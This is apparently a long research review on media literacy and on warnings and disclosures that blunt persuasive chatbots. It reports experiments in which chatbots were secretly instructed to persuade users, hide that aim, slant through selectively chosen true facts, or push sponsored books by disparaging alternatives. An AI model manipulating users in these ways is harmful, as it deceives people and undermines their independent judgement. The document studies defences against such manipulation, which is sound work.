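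Lessons on framing and selection explain how reports of the same event can leave different impressions. A report on a train strike may open with stranded passengers or with the drivers' pay, and every sentence in both versions may be true. Students learn to ask which facts the writer chose and what someone on the other side would have added.

Lateral reading means judging a source by leaving it and checking what independent sources say about it. Education researchers took the method from professional fact-checkers, who open new browser tabs before spending time on an unfamiliar site. In Civil Beat's *Fact Checking 101* (2025), a founder of the American curriculum Civic Online Reasoning describes teaching students to "vet the messenger" as well as the message.

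A lesson plan in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, by Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, shows how this works. The class first examines the Against Malaria Foundation's website without leaving it, which the researchers call vertical reading. Students may become suspicious because the address ends in .com, the design is plain and there are red tabs for donations. They then look elsewhere and find that GiveWell, which rates charities, considers the foundation highly cost-effective. Next they examine a post by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with more than 280,000 followers, which gives a specific fact and links to an article. They learn from other websites that Mercola sells dietary supplements and that the US Food and Drug Administration warned him and his company three times about illegal health claims.

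In both examples, students who judged by appearance would probably have reached the wrong conclusion. MediaSmarts' *Can Media Literacy Backfire?* warns that misinformation lessons can do harm if they ignore how well people who spread disinformation imitate the traditional signs of reliability.

### Average effects and short tips

In 2012, Jeong, Cho and Hwang combined the results of 51 media-literacy interventions and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations on outcomes ranging from knowledge of the media to attitudes and behaviour. Effects were larger in courses with more sessions and smaller in courses with more components, which suggests that teachers should spend more time on less material.

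Newer meta-analyses concentrate on misinformation. Huang, Jia and Yu (2024), in *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, combined 49 experiments with 81,155 participants and found that the training generally helped. *Can Media Literacy Intervention Improve Fake News Credibility Assessment?* found that training improved people's judgement of fake news by 0.53 standard deviations across 33 studies, with a wide plausible range of 0.29 to 0.78. Games were the most effective form of training in that analysis. However, discernment also requires judging true news correctly.

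In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, Guess and colleagues (2020) tested tips that Facebook had shown to users in 14 countries, such as being sceptical of headlines that make shocking claims. After the 2018 US midterm elections, they randomly assigned some of 4,907 Americans to read ten of these tips. All participants then rated the accuracy of headlines on a scale from 1 to 4.

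The tips lowered accuracy ratings of false headlines by 0.20 points and of mainstream headlines by 0.05. This made the gap between the two 0.15 points, or 26.5%, wider than in the control group. The share of people who considered a false headline accurate fell from 32% to 24%. About three weeks later, the gap was only 0.05 points wider than in the control group.

Participants also rated "hyperpartisan" headlines, which were technically factual but slanted. The tips lowered those ratings by 0.18 points, nearly as much as for false headlines. This result is especially relevant to biased chatbots because it suggests that a few minutes of reading can make people warier of slanted material even when the facts are right. But each headline appeared as a Facebook preview that included the website's domain name, so people may have been judging the outlet, and a chatbot's reply would not give them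 that clue.

The researchers repeated the experiment in India with 3,273 people online, most of them university graduates, and found an improvement of about 17% that had disappeared by the second survey. Among 3,744 people interviewed face to face in a largely rural area, the tips had no detectable effect. Only 11% of this group used WhatsApp, compared with 90% of the online group, so they had little experience judging news on a screen. Such tips may help only people who already know the medium.

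### Lessons and longer courses

Wineburg and colleagues developed their lateral-reading lessons in a pilot with 441 high-school students, who did better on a test of online judgement after six one-hour lessons than before. The pilot had no comparison group, but its results led the researchers to teach fewer strategies and spend more time on lateral reading. They then ran a larger trial in government classes across an urban school district, with groups of students assigned at random. According to Digital Inquiry Group's summary of the trial, students who had the lessons improved significantly at judging the credibility of online content. In one task, students had to decide whether a website about climate change, sponsored by fossil-fuel companies, was reliable. The test did not measure what they believed about the climate.

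A trial with 2,666 German adults had weaker results. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) compared checking the news outlet through lateral reading with checking the specific claim through an online search. Both strategies showed small improvements in discernment, some of which could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, the trained groups were no longer detectably better than the control group, which had also improved.

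Learn to Discern, a programme run by the non-profit IREX, trained more than 15,000 Ukrainians to recognize propaganda and manipulated news. Local trainers taught people from their own workplaces and communities, usually for about half a day. A year and a half later, Murrock and colleagues compared 207 participants with 205 untrained people of similar age, gender, region and education. Everyone analysed a manipulative story about school reform and an objective one about a shooting at the border. The trained group scored 13% higher on the manipulative story and 28% higher on knowledge of the news industry. Its 6% advantage on the objective story was not statistically significant.

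These differences are notable after so long, but people were not randomly assigned to the course, and those who chose to attend may already have been better at spotting propaganda or more interested in the news. Asking them to recall their earlier behaviour does not solve this problem. Only 32% of participants in the follow-up recalled cross-checking news before the training, whereas 60% of people surveyed at the start of the programme had said they did.

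The best evidence on longer courses comes from Bihar, the poorest state in India. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (*Countering Misinformation Early*, 2025) recruited 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 from 583 villages and randomly assigned about half of the villages to a course on misinformation, with four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks and homework in between. Students learned about psychological and media biases, practised checking sources and claims, and acted out conversations with relatives who spread false stories. All the examples were about health. Students in the other villages took four English classes, so both groups attended a course.

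Afterwards, the students who took the misinformation course were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true stories from false ones. Only two of the eight stories had come up in class. When the researchers phoned 2,059 of the students four months later, the trained group's advantage was still 0.26 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.31 on political stories from the 2024 Indian election, although the course had deliberately avoided politics. The parents of trained students also did better than other parents on health stories, which suggests that students shared what they learned.

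This course may have succeeded because it involved more teaching. Amar and colleagues report that all earlier media-literacy trials in the Global South had found no effect. One of these, Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, tested an hour of training in India during the 2019 elections. But the Bihar course also differed in other ways, including its government backing, specially recruited teachers and discussions among classmates, and the researchers could not tell which differences mattered.

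The students' success with political stories is good evidence that media-literacy habits can carry over between subjects. Applying them to a chatbot is a larger step because the kind of source also changes. Only 19% of the Bihar students used the internet, and they judged short statements made by other people rather than explanations a program wrote in answer to their questions.

### Partisan news and the problem of attitudes

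Political knowledge does not seem to replace media-literacy education. Kahne and Bowyer found in *Educating for Democracy in a Partisan Age* that media-literacy education improved people's judgements of the accuracy of political claims, while political knowledge did not. One possible reason is that knowledgeable people can use what they know to defend claims that suit their side.

Media-literacy messages can also affect political groups differently. Vraga and Tully (2015), in *Media Literacy Messages and Hostile Media Perceptions*, showed people a short public-service announcement before a political programme. The announcement changed only conservatives' ratings of the host. They rated a neutral or conservative host higher and a liberal host lower. If people apply the lesson mainly to the other side, it could leave them more vulnerable to a chatbot biased towards their own side. However,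 Guess and colleagues found no consistent pattern of this kind in their experiments, and Amar and colleagues found no sign that the Bihar course's effects depended on which party people supported.

In a later experiment, run about a week before the 2016 US election, Vraga and Tully (2019, *Engaging with the other side*) showed participants one of four media-literacy advertisements or an unrelated one, then tracked which news they chose on a simulated news site. According to News Co/Lab's *How news literacy messages can change the way people seek out news* (2019), 522 people took part. In the control group, Republicans favoured news from their own side more than Democrats did. After three of the four advertisements, that difference was not statistically significant. The advertisements did not reduce avoidance of news from the other side among either party's supporters.

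*Influence of Political Orientation on Civic Online Reasoning Strategies*, a study of 364 college students, found that liberal and unaffiliated students used Wikipedia more after lessons on lateral reading, but conservative students did not. Students' trust in the recommended sources may affect whether they use the method.

None of these trials measured how far a slanted message changes people's views on its subject, and neither did most studies of inoculation games and videos. Guess and colleagues and the German researchers asked people to judge news. Wineburg and colleagues tested how students evaluated sources, and Murrock and colleagues how people analysed stories. Vraga and Tully measured people's views of a programme and its host in one experiment and which news people chose in the other.

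In the Bihar trial, trained students relied less on alternative medicine and were less hesitant about vaccines, and their health preferences improved overall by 0.21 standard deviations. But the last class covered the importance of vaccines, so students may simply have accepted what their teachers told them. The trial did not test whether the new attitudes would withstand a misleading message.

### Trust in accurate news

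A common objection to media-literacy training is that it makes people suspicious of everything. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* draws on lie-detection research to explain how this could happen. People normally assume that others are telling the truth, so they recognize true messages more often than false ones. When researchers make them suspicious, they get better at catching false messages but worse at recognizing true ones. This is a change in response bias, like the one critics found with inoculation games.

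The harm could be considerable, because people already tend to be too doubtful. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that even without training, people rated true news as much more accurate than false news. However, they were somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. A lesson that adds doubt would lead them to reject more true news.

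Some training has also made people more sceptical of accurate information. In *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, tips made American adults more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. In the experiments by Guess and colleagues, belief in mainstream headlines fell about a quarter as much as belief in false headlines in the United States, and just over half as much in the Indian online group. The drop for mainstream headlines was undetectable in both countries by the second survey. The Bihar students also became slightly more sceptical of true statements, but this had faded after four months, while their greater resistance to false statements remained.

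Other studies found no loss of trust, or even a gain. Vraga, Tully and colleagues (2012), in *Modifying perceptions of hostility and credibility of news coverage*, showed people a media-literacy video before a news story about biofuels. Those who saw the video found the story more credible and trusted the media more, perhaps because understanding how journalists work made ordinary reporting seem less hostile. In Ukraine, trained and untrained people reported similar trust in the news.

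The objection is therefore a fair warning about badly designed lessons, but it does not apply to all media-literacy training. The effect probably depends on what people are taught to do. General advice to be sceptical gives them a reason to doubt every headline, whereas lateral reading can leave them with a better opinion of a source, as with the malaria charity. Spotting manipulation also seems to be a separate skill from recognizing good reporting. In the Ukrainian study, scores on the manipulative story were unrelated to scores on the objective one in both the trained and untrained groups.

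### A chatbot's answer about rent control

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether rent control is a good idea. The reply is clear, and every claim in it is accurate. It explains that limits on rent can discourage construction, lead landlords to sell flats or neglect repairs, and favour people who already have a lease over people looking for one. It does not mention that rent control can help tenants stay in their homes, or that some laws exempt new buildings to avoid discouraging construction. The tenant has never studied the subject and finds the explanation helpful.

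Asking who made the message and why is of little help to the tenant. The worksheet by Wineburg and colleagues has questions about which organization is behind the information, what other sources say about it and how reliable it is. The tenant can name the company that developed the chatbot and may find reports on its political leanings, but won't learn from them what the system prompt says or why this reply left out the benefits to tenants. Students who look up the climate website can learn that fossil-fuel companies sponsor it, which is relevant to everything on the site. Knowing who developed a chatbot is much less informative, because the same model may give a balanced answer about rent control on one website and a slanted one on another.

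The chatbot's answer also gives the tenant no author, date, domain name or advertisements to examine. This matters little, because teachers of lateral reading advise against relying on such features. Fluent prose may create the same unearned confidence as a professional-looking website.

A more serious problem is that nobody else has seen the chatbot's reply. If a newspaper publishes a one-sided column about rent control, economists, readers and fact-checkers can respond to it, and anyone who searches for the headline can find their responses. The chatbot wrote its reply for one person and may give the next person a different one, so a search will not turn up any criticism of it.

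Questions about framing and omissions still work, because answering them requires only the text. The tenant can list the people whom rent control affects and check whether the reply covers each group. The reply covers landlords, builders and people looking for a flat, but contains almost nothing about what current tenants gain. Someone with no knowledge of housing policy could notice this. A tenant who does not know that new buildings can be exempt would find it much harder to notice that the reply leaves out that exemption.

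The tenant could also ask the chatbot for the best arguments on the other side. If the slant comes from training, the chatbot may answer reasonably. A chatbot instructed to persuade may give a weak version of those arguments and then dismiss them, as the conservative chatbot in the zoning conversation dismissed its user's objection.

Leaving the chat is the most useful habit, but the tenant also has to know what to search for. Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* already teaches students to check a chatbot's claims through lateral reading, which is a good way to find errors. In this example every claim would check out, and the tenant might end up more confident in a one-sided account. The tenant would do better to look for overviews of the research on rent control, preferably from more than one independent source, and compare what they cover with what the reply covers.

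Searching also has risks. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* randomly encouraged some people to search online before judging true and false news articles, and found that searching could increase belief in the false ones. The tenant could make a similar mistake by typing the chatbot's phrases into a search engine, since a search for "rent control reduces housing supply" will tend to find pages that argue that.

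The tenant must also decide that checking is worth the effort. Guess and colleagues tracked the browsing of some of their American participants and found no measurable change in visits to fact-checking sites after people read the tips. An obviously partisan source may remind people of what they have learned. Tully and Vraga (2017), in *Effectiveness of a News Media Literacy Advertisement*, found that a media-literacy message reinforced people's belief in media literacy more when it accompanied a partisan programme than a neutral one. The rent-control reply reads like a neutral explanation, so it gives the tenant little reason to check.

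## Warnings that reduced a chatbot's influence

The tenant who asked about rent control had little reason to check a reply that read like a neutral explanation, but a warning could provide one. Forewarning means telling people that a persuasion attempt is coming, without giving them answers to its arguments. In experiments reported in August and September 2026, short warnings roughly halved the influence of persuasive chatbots on people's political attitudes. A label that only identified the chatbot as an AI made no meaningful difference.

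### How a warning helps people resist

Psychologists studied forewarning long before chatbots existed. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, combined 17 studies in which everyone received a message against their own view and some people received a warning at most 15 minutes beforehand. On average, the message shifted warned people's attitudes 0.38 standard deviations less than it shifted unwarned people's. But in the seven studies that allowed the comparison, warned people still ended up somewhat closer to the message's position than people who had not received the message.

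Warnings reduced persuasion by about the same amount whether they revealed only that the speaker intended to persuade, only the topic and the speaker's position, or all three.

Warnings seem to work by making people think. In 1977 the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo found that people who expected a message against their view on a topic that affected them began thinking of counterarguments before it arrived. When participants wrote down their thoughts after the warning, they ended up further from the message's position than people who had received neither warning nor message. But in three studies where participants did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, the warning had no detectable effect.

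People also need a reason to make the effort. Six experiments compared topics with immediate personal consequences, such as a new exam that students would have to take, with topics that mattered less to the participants. Warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations on the first kind of topic and by almost nothing on the second. This is discouraging because chatbot users often ask about things they are only mildly curious about.

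Another explanation of why warnings work comes from research on advertising. The persuasion knowledge model, proposed by the marketing researchers Friestad and Wright in 1994, holds that people gradually learn why and how others try to influence them, and use this knowledge to decide how to respond. For example, a customer who realizes that a shop assistant earns commission will probably give the assistant's compliment about a coat less weight, but may still buy the coat. The model implies that a disclosure helps most when it reveals an intention that people had not recognized.

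A warning supplies only one part of an inoculation, the threat. It lacks the weakened argument and the refutation, so people have to find their own answers to the chatbot's arguments, which is a drawback for someone who knows nothing about the topic. But nobody has to predict what the chatbot will argue, which was one of the main obstacles to inoculating people against chatbots.

A warning may make people examine a message more carefully without making them feel threatened, so warnings could work even though Banas and Rains found that threat did not significantly increase resistance. Wood and Quinn left inoculation studies out of their analysis, so their result is evidence that warnings can work without refutations.

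### A four-sentence warning about language models

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave Americans a four-sentence warning before a conversation with a persuasive chatbot. Participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. They also read that models sometimes make honest mistakes, but that someone can also "prompt" them to pursue goals besides accuracy, such as persuasion or manipulation. The last sentence explained that a model may select information that favours one side. The warning did not mention the topic of the conversation.

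In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. Before and after the conversation, they answered four questions about housing and zoning on scales from 0 to 100. They also chose whether a $100 donation should go to an organization that opposes gentrification or one that promotes zoning reform. The researchers averaged the five answers into one score. The warning reduced the shift in this score by 1.81 points, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.89.

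In the second study, 1,216 people talked with xAI's Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political issues, such as the minimum wage, the death penalty or support for Israel. They received no warning, the general warning, or the general warning plus a specific one, which revealed that the AI had instructions to persuade them and which side it would take. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points and the combination reduced it by 3.50. Only the combination's effect was statistically significant, though both results were close to the usual threshold.

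The researchers found no significant difference between the general and specific warnings. This matters because users rarely know which side a chatbot favours, but a teacher can give everyone the same general warning. However, both estimates had a margin of error of more than three points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the specific warning.

Orchinik and Rand combined the two studies and found that warnings reduced the average shift by 48.1%, with a plausible range of 36.8% to 59.5%. The general warning alone reduced it by 45.9%.

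They also asked participants how much they trusted generative AI in general. The warnings lowered this trust by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that the warnings did not turn people against AI altogether. It does not show that people became more discerning, because every participant talked with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, discussed in the section on apparent neutrality, reported a slight fall in trust after warnings about a chatbot's partisan bias.

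### Why the reduction looks smaller in points

Two of Orchinik and Rand's results seem to conflict. Without a warning, people's attitudes moved an average of 8.42 points in the direction the chatbot argued for, so a 48.1% reduction would be about 4 points. But when the researchers combined the reductions in points instead of percentages, the average was only 2.06 points, about a quarter of 8.42.

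The researchers first calculated a separate percentage for each type of conversation. The housing study provided two percentages, one for factual and one for emotional appeals. The second study provided 30, one for each of the two warnings on each of the 15 issues. The researchers then averaged the 32 percentages, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The averages in points use different weights, so dividing one by the other need not give the same percentage.

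An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a warning halves a chatbot's influence in two studies, from 4 points to 2 in one and from 14 to 7 in the other. The average percentage reduction is 50% however the studies are weighted. But suppose the first study is much more precise and gets 90% of the weight when the reductions in points are averaged, while the original shifts are weighted equally. The average reduction is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.5 points, and the average original shift is 9 points. Dividing 2.5 by 9 gives a reduction of only 28%.

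Something similar probably happened here. The housing study was the larger of the two, and the combined reduction of 2.06 points is close to that study's 1.81. The 8.42-point average is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.50 to 16.34 points, so a percentage calculated from it would mean little.

Part of the 8.42-point shift may not be persuasion. The chatbots argued against each participant's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle of the scale. People who give a strong answer often give a slightly milder one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. This drift affects people with and without a warning, so the comparison between them is still fair. But it makes the original shift look larger, so the percentage reduction understates the true reduction in persuasion.

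The percentage may also be too large because the second study had only about 27 people for each combination of issue and warning condition. If the people without a warning happened to shift unusually far on one issue, the warning would look more effective on that issue. The percentage would also look more precise, and so count for more in the average. "About half" is therefore a reasonable summary of these two studies but not an exact measurement. A third experiment, which did not need to combine percentages, had a similar result.

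### Revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot about one of 60 policy proposals (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They chose proposals on which chatbots had been relatively persuasive in an earlier study. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, argued for the proposal using facts and evidence and was instructed to hide its aim. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

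The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first group saw an ordinary chat window. The second first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their conversation partner was a chatbot, not a person. The continue button appeared only after ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. The third group's card also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would promote and that it would not admit this during the conversation. The card quoted part of the chatbot's system prompt, and the banner also stated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The chatbot's software did not receive information about which group a participant was in, so the chatbot could not adapt to the disclosure.

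| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) | Participants who openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 7.5% |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points | 15.5% |

The AI label did not reduce the shift. An ordinary significance test could not establish this, because a study with too few participants can miss a real difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the results rule out an effect large enough to matter. Before collecting the data, they decided that an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. After adjusting for people's initial attitudes and the policy issue, they found a difference of 0.06 points between the label and no label, with a plausible range from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole range lies within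 the 3.7-point limits, and any effect of the label was probably no more than about 2 points.

Revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with either of the other groups. The estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues. Participants rated the importance of these issues at only about 43 out of 100 on average, so the result is more encouraging than the older studies in which warnings seemed to work only on topics with personal consequences.

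Participants who knew the chatbot's aim also argued back more. On a seven-point scale, they scored 0.49 points higher than the label group on questions about whether they had looked for flaws and thought of contrary information. They were about twice as likely to write a phrase such as "not convinced" or "I disagree" in the chat. They were not significantly angrier, which suggests they resisted by thinking about the arguments, not just out of resentment at the attempt to influence them. But the researchers asked about counterarguing after measuring attitudes, so they could not show that it caused the resistance.

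Everyone had to complete at least two rounds of conversation and could continue to six. People who had learned the chatbot's aim from the instructions wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no label, 3.4 on average compared with 3.0, so they did not avoid its influence by leaving early. Outside an experiment, some people would probably close the chat as soon as they saw such a card, which this study could not measure.

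Of the participants who saw the disclosure of the chatbot's aim, 79.1% remembered it afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that the reduction was about 8.6 points among people who took the disclosure in. Participants who saw it also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against the campaign. The AI label had no such effect.

This experiment cannot show which part of the disclosure worked. People learned the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide the aim, and the secrecy alone could have put them off. Orchinik and Rand's warnings did not mention secrecy and still reduced the shift by a similar percentage, so secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the two experiments used different chatbots, issues and participants, so the comparison is rough.

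An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 claims as accurate, so the disclosure did not mainly protect people from falsehoods. This is partly good news for users facing a biased chatbot, because warnings that worked only against false claims would not protect them from a slanted selection of true ones. But it also means that people gave less weight to mostly correct information, a problem discussed further in the section on resisting bias without rejecting good information.

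### When people learn only that it is an AI

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label may have failed because people already knew they were talking with an AI chatbot. Even in the group without a label, 98% said afterwards that they had talked with one, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label. An AI label might do more when people do not know who or what wrote a message.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested AI labels with 1,601 Americans in 2024. Each participant read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or named no author. When no author was named, 31% of participants thought an AI had written the message and 39% thought a human had, so the AI label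 gave many readers new information. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it.

The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a plausible range of about 1.9 points in either direction. It also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. But the label described the model as an "expert", which could have offset some distrust of AI.

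Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in an experiment with conversations, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held, and a chatbot then argued against it using facts and evidence. Some people thought they were talking with an AI, and the researchers told others that their partner was an expert. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the AI and the expert. Afterwards, 21% of the expert group wrote that they suspected an AI, but leaving them out did not change the result.

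Experiments have had mixed results. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people debate a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among those who knew their partner was an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought it was human. Participants rated the AI as less neutral, which seemed to explain part of the difference. The researchers had expected people to see a machine as more neutral, and so to be persuaded more when they knew they were talking with one. The researchers had excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking with a human. These people may have been unusually hard to persuade, although they resembled the remaining participants in age, education and initial belief.

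Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be more cautious about AI when their health is at stake, or may have become more cautious over time. Greater caution over time does not easily explain Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's null result from July 2026. More likely, their participants recognized the chatbot without being told, while Ballot's comparison group believed they were talking with a person. Learning that a supposed human is a machine may therefore reduce its influence on some topics, but someone who opens a chatbot app to ask about rent control already knows it is a machine.

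The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that earlier research on AI labels was also mixed. In one experiment, people judged identical arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI instead of a human. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that ratings of a political message's quality do not necessarily match how far it changes attitudes.

### The European disclosure rule

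Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI system, partly to help users judge how far to trust its replies. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that users must be told explicitly that they are talking to an AI, no later than the first interaction. A sentence in the terms and conditions or a general notice that a website uses AI is not enough.

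Companies can leave out the notice if it is obvious that the system is an AI, but the European Commission interprets this exception narrowly. An average member of the likely audience must have almost no doubt that it is an AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers would qualify, for example. Companies cannot use the exception for a public chatbot if children or other vulnerable people may use it and find it less obvious that it is an AI.

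Article 50 can help people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a human, and it may prevent some kinds of fraud. But in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a prominent AI label that followed the logic of Article 50 didn't reduce persuasion or make people feel more manipulated. A company could also comply with Article 50 and still instruct its chatbot to favour one side.

The guidelines require AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a hotel or negotiating a contract, to also disclose whom they are acting for. A user can then ask what that person might want, which is similar to asking who made a message and why, as in media literacy. But the user still won't know what instructions the agent was given.

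Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that lawmakers could learn from the EU's separate rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to label political advertisements and name their sponsors. A similar rule could require companies to disclose the aim of a persuasive chatbot. It would depend on honest reporting, so the researchers argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. It would also not reveal any bias that a model acquired in training, because the company may have no aim to disclose.

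### Turning a warning into a lesson

These experiments suggest that a lesson on AI should teach people that whoever deploys a chatbot can instruct it to persuade, and that the chatbot can do so by choosing which true facts to mention. Orchinik and Rand conveyed both points in four sentences. Teaching people to recognize an AI would not protect them from a chatbot they have chosen to consult.

Unlike Fisher and colleagues, Orchinik and Rand randomly assigned people to receive a small amount of information about AI, so they could attribute the smaller shift to that information. This is direct evidence that a little AI literacy can reduce a chatbot's influence, at least for a few minutes.

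It is less clear that participants learned anything new. Many may have already known that companies can instruct a chatbot to take sides, but not thought of it during the conversation. If the warning mainly reminded them, a lesson would have to both teach this fact and make people remember it while using a chatbot, perhaps weeks later and without a prompt.

It may also matter when people realize that a chatbot is trying to influence them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had seen no label were fairly aware of this by the end. They scored about 4.6 out of 7 on questions about it, compared with about 5.2 among people who had read the chatbot's instructions, yet their attitudes had shifted twice as far. Fisher and colleagues also found no significant difference in the shift between people who noticed their chatbot's slant and people who missed it. People who recognize persuasion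 only near the end may have already accepted many of the arguments. The experiments did not test this explanation, but it would be a reason to teach people to consider a chatbot's possible aims before they start asking questions.

None of the chatbot experiments tested a delay between the warning and the conversation. Wood and Quinn's review of older research does not fill this gap, because it included only warnings given at most 15 minutes before the message. In three of the studies they reviewed, participants filled in a short questionnaire after the warning and received the message five to ten minutes later, and the warning no longer had a detectable effect. Delay alone did not seem to be the cause, because in three studies of topics that people cared about, a delay of two to ten minutes strengthened resistance, probably by giving people time to think of counterarguments. But someone who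 attends a lesson on Monday and consults a chatbot on Friday will have had many distractions in between.

A permanent warning in the chat window would avoid the delay, but users might stop noticing it. The European Commission mentions this risk for AI notices, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect of their disclosure banner could weaken as people get used to it. The banner stayed visible throughout the chat, but each participant had only one conversation.

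The warnings also came from researchers, who knew that the chatbot was trying to persuade. Real users rarely see a chatbot's instructions, and a company that wants to influence them secretly has no reason to reveal its aim. That leaves users with general warnings, which apply to every chatbot, biased or not. A user who takes such a warning literally would be as suspicious of a balanced answer about rent control as of a slanted one. If many chatbots turn out to give balanced answers, the user may reasonably start to ignore the warning.

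## Warnings that failed, and possible reasons

In two other projects, researchers warned people about a biased AI system, but the warnings did not clearly reduce its influence. One system suggested sentences to people writing essays, and the other recommended books to shoppers. Whatever limited these warnings could also limit a lesson on AI.

### A writing assistant with a hidden slant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About two-thirds of them had help from a writing assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model. Whenever they paused, the assistant suggested a continuation of their text, which they could accept word by word. A hidden instruction made the assistant argue that social media is either good or bad for society.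 The researchers had to insert a second instruction just before each writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise produced text agreeing with people who argued strongly for the other side.

Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. Even so, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant thought social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant moved opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations. Only 10% of people who probably already agreed with their assistant's slant, and 30% of those who probably didn't, thought the suggestions were unbalanced.

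Four of the five researchers later worked on a follow-up that tested warnings, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). It reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes both designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone, another used an assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, and a third read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing without it. On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the information in the arguments cannot explain the whole shift.

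In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's opinion changed. The opinions of people who used the assistant shifted towards its side, while those of the control group did not. Warning some participants about the assistant's bias before they started writing did not reduce the shift, nor did telling others about it immediately afterwards.

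Most participants disagreed that the assistant had influenced them. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who used it considered its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

### A chatbot that promoted books

In the shopping experiments by Salvi and colleagues, people chose a sponsored book nearly three times as often with a chatbot told to promote those books as with a search page. Another group used a chatbot that displayed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. That group chose sponsored books about as often as the search group, so the persuasion came mainly from the chatbot's descriptions rather than the chat format or the order of the books.

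The researchers then told 400 people in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and put a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. More than half still chose a promoted book.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
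| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

The warning and labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They also did little to change the chatbot's tactics, although it now sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Across the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the tactics most closely associated with choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. The labels marked only the sponsored books, but much of the persuasion seems to have been in the descriptions of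 the other books.

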